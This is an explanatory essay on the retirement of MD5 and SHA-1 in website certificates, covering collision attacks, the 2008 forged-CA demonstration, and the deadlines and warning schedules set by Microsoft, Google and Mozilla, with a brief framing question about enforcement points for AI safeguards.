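# How Browsers and Certificate Authorities Retired SHA-1 Certificates, and Whether AI Has Similar Points of Enforcement

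## How certificates depend on a hash function, and how MD5 certificates were forged

SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which for SHA-1 is 160 bits long. The US standards institute NIST proposed it in 1995, and it came to be used in the signatures on most website certificates, which let a browser confirm which site it has reached. Cryptographers found weaknesses in SHA-1 in 2005, but the organisations that sign certificates kept using it for roughly another ten years. They gave it up only after Microsoft, Google and Mozilla announced dates from which their software would stop accepting it. By 2017 the main browsers refused it.

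AI developers also rely on protective measures, such as filters, isolated test environments and access rules, and some of these fail. The history of SHA-1 is relevant to who, if anyone, could make the whole industry drop a failed measure. Browser makers were able to do this with SHA-1 because of their position in the certificate system.

### From the site to the root

When someone opens an https address, the browser first asks the web server for its certificate. The certificate ties a name, such as that of a bank's website, to a public key, and the bank keeps the matching private key on its server. Without a check like this, anyone able to redirect the connection could put up a copy of the bank's site and collect passwords.

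The browser accepts the certificate because a certificate authority (CA) has signed it. A CA is an organisation that checks who controls a website and vouches for the result with a digital signature. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) lists the fields the signature covers, including a serial number, a validity period, the names of the CA and the site, and the site's public key. Another signed field holds a flag, "CA = TRUE" or "CA = FALSE". If the flag is FALSE, the certificate only identifies a website, but if it is TRUE, the holder of the key may also sign certificates for others. A forger who can change the flag to TRUE without invalidating the signature can therefore act as a CA.

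A CA usually keeps its most valuable key, the root key, for signing a small number of subordinate CA certificates. Each of these authorises another key to sign certificates for sites. The browser checks the site's certificate with the key in the subordinate certificate, then checks the subordinate certificate with the root key. Cooper, in a document for Internet engineers, wrote that in general software must establish the validity of every certificate in the chain leading to a key it already trusts, the "trust anchor".

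A root certificate is signed with its own key, which proves very little, since anyone can generate a key and sign a certificate with it. The browser accepts the root because the maker of the browser or the operating system put it on a list of trusted roots that ships with the software. *Using Trust Anchor Constraints* (2010) explains that the standard checking procedure needs only the root's name and key, and Servo's certificate-checking code, *trust anchor.rs*, does not test whether a root has signed itself. In *Intent to Deprecate*, Ryan Sleevi (2014), an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, told a reader worried about SHA-1 roots that the root certificate is "merely a delivery mechanism" for a name and a key. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave the same answer to a reader of its *Phasing Out Certificates with SHA-1 based Signature Algorithms*, saying that Firefox trusts a root because Mozilla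 included it, however the CA signed it. An old root with a SHA-1 or even an MD5 signature therefore does no harm by itself, but the hash function matters for every certificate below the root.

### What a collision lets an attacker do

Certificates depend on a hash function because the CA signs a hash of the certificate's contents rather than the contents themselves. If two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

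Pairs of different inputs with the same hash must exist, because a hash function maps an unlimited number of possible inputs to a fixed number of outputs. A good hash function makes these pairs infeasible to find. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker starts from a given input and searches for a different one with the same hash. In a collision attack, the attacker can choose both inputs and needs only to make their hashes match.

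Finding a collision is far easier than finding a second preimage. For a hash of k bits, finding a second preimage by trial and error takes about 2^k attempts, since each attempt has one chance in 2^k of hitting the target. A collision can be between any two inputs, so after N attempts the attacker has about N²/2 pairs to compare, each with one chance in 2^k of matching. A match becomes likely once N approaches 2^(k/2). For MD5, the older function with 128-bit hashes, a collision takes about 2^64 attempts and a second preimage about 2^128. For SHA-1, the figures are 2^80 and 2^160. Cryptographers call a function broken when someone finds a method that needs far fewer attempts than these.

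Collisions also come in a weak and a strong form, and the difference decided whether anyone could forge a useful certificate. MD5 processes its input in blocks of 512 bits. It holds an internal state of 128 bits, updates the state with each block, and outputs the final state as the hash. Once two inputs have arrived at the same state after the same number of blocks, they can continue identically and will end with the same hash. In the weak form, the two inputs begin with the same text P, then differ in specially computed blocks C and C′, then share an ending S:

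MD5(P, C, S) = MD5(P, C′, S)

In the strong form, the chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different openings P and P′ at will and computes blocks that bring the two states together afterwards:

MD5(P, C, S) = MD5(P′, C′, S)

The site's name, the serial number and the validity dates are near the beginning of a certificate, so with the weak form of collision both certificates would name the same site. With the strong form, one certificate can name the attacker's own harmless site and the other can name anything.

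To exploit a collision, the attacker has to prepare both certificates before the CA signs, and then get the CA to sign the harmless one. If CAs stop signing with the weak function, attackers can no longer do this, and certificates that honest sites already hold remain safe. A second-preimage attack would be much worse, because the attacker could build a false certificate to match any certificate already in use and reuse its signature without the CA's involvement. Nobody has done this for MD5 or SHA-1. Sotirov and colleagues therefore advised sites with MD5 certificates to do nothing.

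Even after CAs stop issuing certificates that use a weak hash function, a browser that accepts the old ones until they expire may accept forgeries too. Bruce Morton, of the CA Entrust, argued in reply to Sleevi that once CAs stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates, only second preimages would remain a concern, and that those were unlikely before the last certificate expired in 2019. Sleevi answered that a browser can't reliably tell when a CA issued a certificate, because the start date is just a field in the file, and CAs regularly set it earlier than the true date, for good reasons and bad. Sotirov and colleagues had made a related point about MD5. A forger can write any date into a forged certificate, so a browser that still accepts old MD5 certificates will accept forgeries that look old. Morton was right that honest sites' certificates were in no danger of being copied. But a ban on issuance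 protects users only if every CA obeys it and no one forged a certificate before the ban, while a browser that rejects the hash function altogether protects them even if those conditions don't hold.

### Why one CA can endanger every site

A browser normally accepts a certificate for a site from any CA it trusts, without checking whether the site actually uses that CA. A forger who obtains a subordinate CA certificate from the least careful trusted CA can therefore impersonate every site on the web, including sites whose own certificates use a strong hash function and sites that have no certificate. A bank cannot protect itself from this attack by choosing its CA carefully.

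The makers of the lists can repair this, but site owners cannot, and users can do little more than inspect certificates by hand. Each maker runs a root programme, which decides which CAs its software trusts. CA/Browser Forum's *Browser/OS Information* page names Adobe, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle as owners of such lists, along with Opera, which gave up its own programme in 2013. A root programme can attach conditions to a place on its list. Mozilla's written policy on hash functions, for instance, allowed SHA-1 only until a practical collision attack on certificates was imminent. A root programme can also remove a CA. The browser then no longer trusts the key that the CA's certificates lead up to, and visitors to its customers' sites get an error message. A CA excluded from the major lists has almost nothing left to sell to public websites.

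Browser makers' threat to stop trusting a CA is powerful but awkward to carry out, because the first people it hurts are customers who have done nothing wrong. A larger CA has more such customers, which partly explains why browser makers spent years on warnings and persuasion.

CAs and browser makers also write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Bylaws* describe it as a voluntary gathering without corporate status and with "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Voting members are either certificate issuers (the CAs) or certificate consumers (makers of browsers and other software that processes certificates). To pass, a ballot needs two thirds of the votes cast by issuers and at least half plus one of the votes cast by consumers, with at least one vote in favour from each group. Abstentions do not count towards either share. The first bylaws (CA/Browser Forum,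 2012) already had both thresholds. *Ballot 118* (CA/Browser Forum, 2014), the vote on SHA-1, stated the consumer threshold as more than 50% of the browsers and set a quorum of nine members. The quorum is now more than half of the currently active members.

In practice few consumers vote. CA/Browser Forum's *Members* page lists thirteen, from Apple and Google to small suppliers of e-mail software. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC095v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2026) reported that 24 CAs but only two consumers, Apple and Mozilla, had voted on a routine clean-up of the rules in February 2026. All voted in favour. The ballot needed yes votes from half of the voting consumers plus one, which in this case meant both, so a no from either Apple or Mozilla would have defeated it. Among the CAs, it would have taken nine no votes.

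Each group can therefore block the other inside the Forum. Browser makers have more power outside it, because one that loses a vote can still impose the same rule through its root programme or by changing its software. CAs have no comparable option.

### MD5: from a known weakness to a forged CA

This dependence on a hash function became a problem with MD5 before it did with SHA-1. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest announced MD5 in 1991. According to Sotirov and colleagues, other researchers pointed out weaknesses in its design in 1993 (Sleevi dates the first demonstration to 1995), and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented an actual collision. It was the weaker kind, in which the two colliding messages have identical openings. That December, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky wrote a paper titled "MD5 to be considered harmful someday".

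In 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Wang built two certificates with the same MD5 hash and different public keys. They hid the collision blocks inside the keys, which look like random data anyway. Both certificates named the same holder, so a criminal could have done little with them. In his 2007 master's thesis, Marc Stevens presented a method for chosen-prefix collisions, which allowed the two certificates to carry different names. Real CAs still seemed safe because the attacker has to fix everything in front of the collision blocks before computing them, including the serial number and validity period, which the CA fills in later.

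In July 2008 Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger set out with Alexander Sotirov, Jacob Appelbaum, David Molnar and Dag Arne Osvik to see whether they could predict those two fields at a real CA. They spent a week collecting more than 100,000 certificates from the web, about 30,000 of which came from CAs that Firefox trusted. Six CAs had issued certificates with MD5 signatures during 2008, four years after the first collision. About 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates used MD5, and 97% of those came from the RapidSSL brand.

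RapidSSL was also the easiest to predict. Its automated system issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer confirmed the purchase, so the team could predict the validity period. It numbered certificates consecutively, so anyone could learn the current serial number by buying a certificate. Between a Thursday night and a Sunday night, the serial number typically rose by 800 to 1,000. The team picked a number slightly above the one they expected, computed a collision for it, and then bought certificates on the Sunday evening to bring the counter to that number at the right second.

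The heavy part of the computation ran on a cluster of more than 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. For each attempt the consoles worked for about 18 hours and a fast desktop PC for another 3 to 10, and three attempts fitted into a weekend. The researchers put the effort for a collision at somewhat more than 2^51 steps of the hash function. Trial and error would have needed about 2^64, several thousand times as many. They also reckoned that a weekend's work on the consoles equalled 32 years on an ordinary desktop computer. (The weak kind of collision had become trivial by then: Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, their conference slides, give less than a second on one processor core.)

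The team's attempts on the first three weekends failed, either because the certificate was issued a second too late or because another customer's order took the serial number the team wanted. On the fourth weekend, on 3 November 2008, RapidSSL signed an ordinary website certificate whose MD5 hash matched that of a second certificate RapidSSL had never seen. The team copied the signature to the second certificate, which was marked "CA = TRUE", meaning that it belonged to a certificate authority. The purchases cost USD 657, because RapidSSL charged USD 45 for a certificate but reissued each one up to 20 times for free.

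The forgery depended on several small decisions by the CA. If RapidSSL had put random serial numbers on its certificates, the attackers could not have prepared a collision in advance, even with MD5 broken. If its root certificate had forbidden intermediate CAs, software that checked for this restriction would have rejected the forged CA. Sotirov and colleagues recommended both measures to CAs that could not drop MD5 at once, but called such measures "mere band-aids". The second, for example, does not stop a variant of the attack that forges a certificate for a single website.

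They presented the result on 30 December 2008 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin. The same day, de Weger (2008), in *Short announcement*, told a cryptography mailing list that all common browsers would accept the certificate. As precautions, the team had dated the forged CA to August 2004, so that browsers would treat it as long expired, and withheld the details of its improved method. It had also informed the browser makers. The team found that neither Internet Explorer nor Firefox could check by default whether the forged certificate had been revoked, because a browser normally gets the address for that check from the certificate itself, and the forged one had no room for it.

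Verisign, which owned the RapidSSL brand, immediately stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates. It offered customers free replacements and promised to end MD5 in all its site certificates by the end of January 2009. Stevens later described the responses of CAs and browsers as "quick and adequate". By June 2009 the team considered it safe to publish its code, since the major CAs had stopped using MD5 almost half a year earlier. Most CAs had moved to SHA-1 on their own before the demonstration. RapidSSL, the CA most useful to an attacker, had kept using MD5 despite four years of warnings and dropped it only after the attack was demonstrated.

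Browsers took much longer to stop accepting MD5. The researchers had suggested warning users, and had described blocking as possible "but rather drastic". Three in ten certificates in their survey sample used MD5, so a browser that blocked them would have raised errors on a large part of the secure web. According to Sleevi, Chrome dropped MD5 only in December 2011, shortly after Apple's iOS and ahead of most other browsers. Around 5% of the Internet still used it, and the share was considerably higher among security products that companies install on their own networks. Some of these products stopped working, which surprised the companies that used them. Chrome's engineers remembered this when planning for SHA-1.

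In 2012 security firms found Flame, a piece of espionage malware that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had forged a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft, which let them pass the malware off as a genuine Windows update. They could forge it because a Microsoft licensing service still issued certificates that had MD5 signatures and were also valid for signing software. Stevens examined the forged certificate and concluded that Flame's makers had used a chosen-prefix collision of a kind not previously published, so they had cryptographers of their own.

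Flame exploited software signing, so no change to the way browsers check websites would have stopped it. Sotirov and colleagues had warned in 2008 that the same attack might work there. The CAs that sold website certificates had stopped signing with MD5, but part of Microsoft's infrastructure still used it, even though Microsoft ran a major root programme. For four years, the only forged CA known to the public was one that researchers had made and deliberately rendered harmless, so people could easily have concluded that nobody else had tried.

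### SHA-1 in 2011

Most of the CAs that abandoned MD5 had switched to SHA-1. Sotirov and colleagues listed it among the acceptable alternatives, but they warned against building it into new products and cited experts who expected it to be broken as MD5 had been. Weaknesses made public in 2005 showed that finding a SHA-1 collision would take fewer than the 2^80 steps needed by trial and error. That November, *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) discussed the attacks on hash functions for the engineers who maintain Internet standards. NIST advised replacing SHA-1 by 2010. SHA-2, a stronger family of hash functions, had been available since 2001, and one of its members, SHA-256, could replace SHA-1 in certificates.

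No attack using a SHA-1 collision was known yet. In 2007 a research group in Graz had estimated that finding a collision of the weaker kind would take fewer than 2^61 steps, and it asked volunteers to lend their computers to the search. After a year and a half, less than a tenth of the search was done. Nobody published a SHA-1 collision until 2017. Meanwhile, sites that switched to SHA-256 lost visitors, because older versions of Windows XP could not check the new signatures. When Mozilla tried the switch on its own site, it lost 145,000 Firefox downloads a week and switched back.

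In 2011 the Forum published its first Baseline Requirements, the common rules for issuing website certificates. They recommended that CAs use SHA-1 only until most browsers supported SHA-256, but set no deadline. Sleevi reported from the Forum's discussions that the CAs did not consider the risk large enough to start moving to SHA-256, partly because any CA that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates would lose its customers to one that still issued them. In August 2014 he wrote that they had still not switched.

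## Microsoft's deadline and Chrome's warnings, 2013 to 2015

### A recommendation with no end date

The CA/Browser Forum adopted its first Baseline Requirements on 22 November 2011, and they took effect on 1 July 2012. According to *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (2011), CAs did not have to follow the requirements until browser and operating system makers adopted and enforced them.

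The end point for SHA-1 was vague as well. According to the CA/Browser Forum's note, it would come when SHA-256 had wide support in browsers "used by a substantial portion of relying-parties worldwide", a relying party being anyone who depends on a certificate. The note did not define "substantial" or name anyone to decide when browsers had reached that point. Windows XP could handle SHA-256 certificates if its owner had installed Service Pack 3, a free update from 2008. But some machines never got the update, and a CA could cite them as a reason to keep using SHA-1 for as long as any were left. Google's engineers later made the recommendation sound firmer, writing in the Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) that all CAs had been urged to leave SHA-1 "as soon as possible".

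Two years after the vote, 98% of certificates worldwide still used SHA-1, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft to Stop Honoring SHA1 Certificates for SSL and Code Signing* (2013). Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) reported that even NIST, the US standards institute, kept using SHA-1 after telling government agencies to stop.

### Microsoft sets dates

On 12 November 2013 Microsoft (2013) changed the conditions of its root programme. After 1 January 2016, CAs in the programme could no longer issue SHA-1 certificates for websites or for code signing, which lets Windows check who made a program. On 1 January 2017, Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates from websites.

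Microsoft gave code signing no such grace year. Entrust's *Microsoft SHA-2 Policy*, a summary by one of the CAs, gives 1 January 2016 both as the day CAs had to stop issuing SHA-1 code-signing certificates and as the day Windows would stop accepting them. Because people run programs for years after the maker signs them, Windows would still accept SHA-1 signatures with a time stamp from before 2016. This large exception would last until Microsoft decided that SHA-1 was vulnerable to pre-image attacks, in which an attacker constructs an input that produces a given hash. In the comments under Microsoft's *[CrossPost] SHA1 Deprecation Policy*, a reader took the different dates for code signing and websites for a typing error. The company replied that it wanted to protect both uses as soon as possible, but that websites would take longer to switch.

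The 2017 deadline affected sales well before 2017 because CAs commonly sold certificates for three years. A three-year SHA-1 certificate sold in December 2013 would expire just before Windows began refusing it, but one sold in February 2014 would stop working in Windows at least a month before it expired. Within days, one commenter wrote that the deadline in effect required CAs to stop selling three-year SHA-1 certificates at once. He doubted that many could switch so fast and asked whether Microsoft might reconsider.

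In *Security Advisory 2880823*, Peteroy (2013) explained Microsoft's reasons by comparing the published attacks on SHA-1 with those on MD5. For MD5, the number of hash computations needed to find an identical-prefix collision fell from 2^40 in 2004 to 2^16 in 2009. For a chosen-prefix collision, the kind needed to forge certificates, it fell from 2^49 in 2006 to 2^39 in 2009. For SHA-1, researchers estimated in 2005 that an identical-prefix collision would take 2^69 computations, and in 2012 they lowered the estimate to 2^61. They also estimated in 2012 that a chosen-prefix collision would take 2^77.1.

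That last figure helps explain why the CAs felt no hurry. Trial and error would take 2^80 computations, so the best published method for forging a SHA-1 certificate was only seven or eight times faster. Peteroy therefore based his case on the trend. The same kind of attack on MD5 had become about a thousand times faster in three years, and he expected attacks on SHA-1 to improve similarly.

Microsoft's policy also included a review, which gave CAs a reason to doubt the deadline. According to the text quoted by InfoQ, Microsoft would consider in mid-2015 whether the security community still thought SHA-1 resistant to pre-image attacks, and whether a significant part of the world's systems was unable to switch to SHA-2. Neither question concerned collisions, the weakness that threatened certificates. SHA-1 was almost certain to remain resistant to pre-image attacks in 2015, and some old devices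 were certain to be unable to switch, so a CA that wanted a delay could expect the review to lead to one.

At a Forum meeting in February 2014, Rick Andrews of Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, remarked that Microsoft might push the date out, and Tom Albertson of Microsoft answered that it would most likely stay where it was. GlobalSign's *Transitioning to SHA-256*, another CA's notice to customers, warned that the review might bring the dates forward. Microsoft did later consider an earlier date for websites. Its *SHA-1 Deprecation Update* (2015) announced in November 2015 that the company was considering June 2016 because attacks on SHA-1 had improved, but the final cut-off still came in 2017. The code-signing date did not change either, although Microsoft had told a reader in 2013 that it made "no warranties" about the exact day. Microsoft's *SHA-1 Code Signing Deprecation in Windows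 beginning January 1, 2016* confirmed that from that date Windows 7 and later would not trust code with a SHA-1 signature and a newer time stamp.

The policy was also hard to understand. In January 2014 Albertson (2014), in *Guidance on Microsoft SHA1 Deprecation Policy*, had to explain to GlobalSign that it covered every kind of certificate under the public roots, including e-mail certificates, but did not apply to the private roots that companies run for their own networks. More than a year later Rick (2015), in *Updates to Microsoft SHA-1 deprecation*, complained on the Forum's mailing list that he had to read five pages of comments to find out what the policy was.

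### Why no CA went first

Attendees at the same February meeting, which Google hosted in Mountain View, spent an hour or more on SHA-1. A Trend Micro employee later posted the minutes in the discussion under Sleevi's proposal. Brian Smith of Mozilla suggested that the Forum limit SHA-1 certificates to one year. Another member suggested that from January 2015 no CA be allowed to issue a SHA-1 certificate that would expire after 1 January 2017. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign objected to a fixed end date because 18- or 20-month certificates are hard to price. Andrews wanted to keep selling three-year certificates and give each customer two, one with each hash function. Sleevi warned that if the Forum could not settle the matter, browser makers would start getting the message out themselves.

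On the day of the meeting, Wilson sent the Forum a draft rule on behalf of the CA DigiCert (*SHA1 Deprecation Ballot*, 2014). It would have banned CAs from issuing SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, the date Microsoft had already imposed. The Forum did not vote on a ban until October, after Google had acted.

When Sleevi proposed Chrome's warnings on 20 August 2014, he blamed much of the delay on competition. If a CA sold only SHA-256 certificates, an online shop with many customers on old Windows XP machines would buy from another CA. The first CA would lose sales immediately, but users would be no safer until the last CA stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates.

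Competition was probably not the whole explanation. Sleevi also wrote that CAs had repeatedly rejected a much milder rule that would have given new customers SHA-256 unless they asked for SHA-1. That rule would have lost CAs few sales, because customers with old machines could still have asked for SHA-1. The CAs that opposed it must have thought the risk too small to justify the trouble, or feared support calls from customers who did not know which hash function they needed.

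Some CAs did adopt SHA-256. In February 2014, Netcraft found that 1.86% of valid certificates used it, more than double the share four months earlier. Go Daddy alone had issued over 61% of the new SHA-256 certificates that year, and GlobalSign began offering them on 31 March. Adding SHA-256 to their range cost these CAs little, but Sleevi thought no CA acting alone would refuse a SHA-1 certificate to a customer who wanted one.

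Sleevi supported his case with data from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates each CA has signed. Of the certificates that Google's logs had recorded from 2012 to 2014, about 14% used SHA-1 and ran beyond 1 January 2016, up from 9.6% for 2012 and 2013. For SHA-1 certificates running beyond 1 January 2017, the share had risen from 4.13% to 6.2%. He concluded that CAs were, if anything, issuing these certificates at a faster rate.

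The figures do not quite prove this. A three-year certificate from 2012 expires in 2015 and one from 2013 expires in 2016, so the share that outlasts a fixed date rises every year even if CAs change nothing. The logs also include certificates that their owners had already replaced, as Sleevi noted. But the figures do show that nine months' notice from Microsoft had not stopped CAs from selling certificates that Windows was going to refuse. Only about 12 organisations accounted for 92% of the SHA-1 certificates that ran past the start of 2016, and about seven accounted for 92% of those that ran past the start of 2017.

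### Chrome's schedule

On 20 August, Sleevi proposed that Chrome mark a site as insecure if its SHA-1 certificate ran past the start of 2016, with harsher treatment for certificates that ran past the start of 2017. Chrome would not show a full-page warning that visitors had to click through. On 5 September, after two weeks of argument with CAs, Google published a gentler version on the Chromium Blog, spread over three releases. Chrome 39 was due in November 2014 and Chrome 40 after the holiday season. Google would finalize the contents of Chrome 41 in the first quarter of 2015 and release it about six to eight weeks later.

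| SHA-1 certificate expires | Chrome 39 | Chrome 40 | Chrome 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2016 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 1 January to 31 May 2016 | Normal | Normal | Minor errors |
| 1 June to 31 December 2016 | Normal | Minor errors | Minor errors |
| 1 January 2017 or later | Minor errors | Neutral | Insecure |

"Minor errors" meant a yellow triangle on the lock in the address bar. "Neutral" meant a blank page icon, the same one Chrome used for a site with no encryption. "Insecure" meant a red X on the lock and a red line through "https". Chrome 41 would also treat scripts and other content loaded from an "insecure" site like unencrypted content inside an encrypted page. Under Sleevi's original plan, the user had to take action before such content would load.

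Chrome used the expiry date of the site's own certificate but checked every signature in the chain below the root. A site with a SHA-256 certificate could therefore still get a warning if a subordinate CA certificate in its chain had a SHA-1 signature. In the August discussion, Sleevi also confirmed that Chrome would not exempt private CAs, as Microsoft had.

Three shops with SHA-1 certificates show how this worked. The first shop's certificate expires in March 2016, so its visitors see a normal lock in Chrome 39 and 40 and the yellow triangle in Chrome 41. The second shop's certificate expires in September 2016, so the triangle appears in Chrome 40 and stays in Chrome 41. The third shop's certificate expires in March 2017, so visitors see the triangle in Chrome 39, no lock in Chrome 40, and a red line through the "https" in Chrome 41. The same CA could have signed all three certificates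 on the same day, and a forger could exploit its use of SHA-1 equally well in each case.

The schedule therefore based penalties on how far a certificate's validity extended past the dates when CAs had to stop issuing SHA-1 and browsers would stop accepting it, rather than on how dangerous the certificate was. A 2017 deadline has no immediate effect in 2014, and a customer who buys a three-year certificate may not think about it until the site breaks. Under Chrome's schedule, a three-year SHA-1 certificate sold in December 2014 triggered a warning from the day of sale, while one valid until December 2015 did not. Customers now had a reason to refuse long-lived SHA-1 certificates, and a CA that offered nothing else would lose those customers. Competition among CAs, which had kept SHA-1 in use, now discouraged them from selling its longest-lived certificates.

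The expiry date was also hard to cheat on. A CA could backdate a certificate, as Sleevi warned and some CAs later did, but setting an earlier expiry date would only have harmed the customer, because the certificate would have stopped working sooner.

Steven Medin, who ran certificate services at Verizon and opposed the plan, explained that even a small yellow triangle would matter to the people who buy certificates. "Any mark other than perfect may as well be an untrusted mark," he wrote.

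### The objections

Bruce Morton of Entrust thought the warnings were unnecessary because SHA-1 certificates could safely be left to expire once CAs stopped issuing them. Besides the problem of false start dates, Sleevi pointed out that browsers would refuse all SHA-1 certificates from 2017, although the last would not expire until 2019, and his main concern was whether site owners would know this. He said that they tended to ignore e-mails from their CAs, and that when browser makers stopped accepting an older kind of short key, hundreds of thousands of sites had suffered from a problem they could easily have fixed.

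He also considered the makers of security products. A vendor of antivirus software or of a device that inspects a company's traffic might need six months to change its product, and its customers might need about twelve more to install the new version. Under one stage of Beattie's alternative plan, warnings would have started in mid-2016, which would have left them about half a year.

Ben Wilson of DigiCert objected that the warning was too severe. He said a red line through "https" would make visitors think something was badly wrong with the site, when nobody had publicly broken SHA-1. He later compared browser icons with traffic lights and the US government's colour-coded terror alerts, in which red stands for the gravest danger. Sleevi answered that an algorithm is not simply broken or unbroken, and that the makers of the Flame malware had attacked MD5 with a method unknown to the public.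 Chrome had to decide, he wrote, whether SHA-1 was secure enough to deserve a sign of security, and everyone involved at Chrome thought it was not.

Andrews of Symantec pointed out that Chrome showed no warning for a site without encryption, so a casual visitor might think it safer than an encrypted site with a SHA-1 certificate. Adrienne Porter Felt of the Chrome team replied that an unencrypted site at least makes no false promise of security. Andrews still had a point. Under the final schedule, a site whose SHA-1 certificate was valid into 2017 looked the same as an unencrypted site in Chrome 40 and worse than one in Chrome 41, even though an eavesdropper could read traffic only on the unencrypted site.

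The longest dispute was over Google's initial plan to introduce all the warnings over about twelve weeks, ending in the shopping season. Medin wrote that large retailers stop all work on their shop servers from late October to mid-February, when installing even one certificate requires a senior vice-president's approval. He also described a bank with 35,000 certificates, whose staff normally spread the work of replacing them over a year. He said preparation would leave them only about eight of the twelve weeks to replace the certificates, at six times their usual workload. Five days earlier, Sleevi had answered similar complaints by pointing out that Heartbleed, a bug that could expose the private keys of web servers, had forced sites to replace certificates in bulk that same year. He thought a site that could not do so in twelve weeks had a more serious problem than SHA-1.

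He also insisted that the CAs had had six months' notice, since the February meeting. Jeremy Rowley, also of DigiCert, and Kirk Hall of Trend Micro checked the minutes and disagreed. The minutes partly support each side. They record Sleevi as saying that Chrome would "have to start taking away your security benefits soon", and another member as saying that Chrome would show a countdown to the day a site stopped working. They do not give a start date in 2014 or mention a penalty for certificates expiring during 2016. CAs could have known that warnings were coming, but they could not have told their customers when they would start or which certificates Chrome would mark.

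The plan was hardest to defend for certificates that expired in 2016. Trend Micro sold no SHA-1 certificates that lasted beyond that year, so its customers complied with Microsoft's policy, and Hall asked why they should have to replace certificates that Windows would accept until they expired. Sleevi answered that such a customer would be stuck at renewal. A shop whose certificate expired in the Christmas season of 2016 could not get another SHA-1 certificate, because CAs would have had to stop issuing them that January, and it might discover only then that its older systems could not handle SHA-256. This is a good reason to inform the shop's owner but a weaker reason to warn its visitors, who could do nothing about the problem and whose connections were as safe as those to a site whose certificate expired in 2015.

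Beattie accused Google of sparing itself from the warnings. Google ran its own CA and replaced its certificates automatically every three months, so google.com could keep SHA-1 until late 2015 without a warning, while companies that bought certificates by the year could not. Sleevi refused to discuss the charge and referred him back to the original message. The rule was the same for everyone, but it favoured organisations that could replace certificates cheaply, and few besides Google could do that in 2014.

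The CAs' objections had some effect. Under the final schedule, Chrome 39 did not warn about certificates that expired in 2016, Chrome 41 was the first version to warn about those expiring in early 2016, and the red line did not appear until 2015. Hall had asked Google to delay the whole change until 1 March 2015, and the harshest stage began at about that time.

### Firefox joins with a quieter plan

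Opera, which builds its browser on the same code as Chrome, announced during the August discussion that it would adopt the same security levels. It planned to remove the security badge from affected sites but not show the red line. Mozilla published its plan on 23 September 2014, agreeing with Microsoft and Google that CAs should not issue SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016 and that browsers should not trust them after 1 January 2017.

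Firefox would show its "Untrusted Connection" error for newly issued SHA-1 certificates from the start of 2016, and for all SHA-1 certificates from the start of 2017. Before then, it would warn only developers, in the Web Console, a window that most users never open. The message there would be more prominent for certificates valid after 1 January 2017. When a reader asked whether users would see anything before 2016, Gervase Markham of Mozilla replied that nothing was currently planned.

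By the autumn of 2014, three large browser makers had agreed on the same two dates, but only Google planned to show the public warnings before those dates. Because of that difference, we can ask, at least roughly, how much the warnings added to the effect of the dates.

### Warnings or deadlines?

The first effects came before Chrome showed any warnings. On 27 August 2014, a week into the discussion, Medin wrote that because of the discussion Verizon was preparing to sell SHA-256 certificates by default and SHA-1 certificates only by exception. CAs had repeatedly rejected a very similar default in the Forum. Verizon had known Microsoft's dates for nine months and had been preparing for them, but Google's threat prompted the change in its offer.

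In August Nick Sullivan, an engineer at CloudFlare, which delivers websites for many customers, protested that its customers had three-year SHA-1 certificates from GlobalSign. He also said that in some countries too many visitors used old Windows XP machines for CloudFlare to switch to SHA-256. Sleevi told him to get SHA-1 certificates that expired at the end of 2015. In November, Sullivan (2014) reported in *CloudFlare and SHA-1 Certificates* that the company had just replaced all its paying customers' certificates with SHA-1 ones that would expire before 2016. Customers on its free plan, whose sites old machines could not reach over https, got SHA-256. Sullivan noted that Google's own site also still used SHA-1.

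The schedule quickly made long-lived SHA-1 certificates unattractive, but it did not force anyone who relied on old machines to give up SHA-1. CloudFlare's paying customers avoided the warning by using shorter-lived SHA-1 certificates. Google had foreseen this and accepted it, because certificates that expired in 2015 could not cause a crisis in 2017.

An early 2015 scan of the million most visited websites in the Alexa ranking found that 19.5% of the sites using https had a SHA-1 certificate that Chrome already marked or would mark once version 41 was out. Of these certificates, 35% expired in 2017 or later, so about 7% of all the https sites in the scan faced the red line within months. Sullivan had written that Chrome's changes affected over 80% of websites, but he probably counted every site with a SHA-1 certificate, including the many whose certificates would expire in 2015 and never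 get a warning.

In the same scan, about two thirds of the roughly 15,000 certificates issued in January 2015 used SHA-256. About a year earlier, roughly 6% to 11% of new certificates used it. This estimate is based on Netcraft's finding that SHA-256's share of all valid certificates grew by between 0.9 and 1.9 percentage points in the four months to February 2014. It assumes that certificates last two years on average, so CAs replace about a sixth of them in four months. The 2015 scan counted popular sites, which may well switch sooner, but that difference can't explain a rise from about a tenth to two thirds.

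Microsoft's approaching deadline also pushed CAs towards SHA-256, so Chrome's warnings explain only part of the switch. From January 2015 even a two-year SHA-1 certificate would outlast Microsoft's date of 1 January 2017, so a careful CA would have moved its two-year customers to SHA-256 that month even without Chrome's warnings. The Forum had also voted for its ban in October, and from 16 January 2015 it advised CAs against issuing SHA-1 certificates that would run past the start of 2017. The effect of the warnings is easier to see with three-year certificates. Under Microsoft's policy alone, CAs should have stopped selling these with SHA-1 at the beginning of 2014, but CloudFlare's certificates from that year show that they continued. They began to stop only when Google threatened to mark such certificates in Chrome. The warnings probably brought the switch forward by a year or more for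 the longest certificates, and by much less for the short ones.

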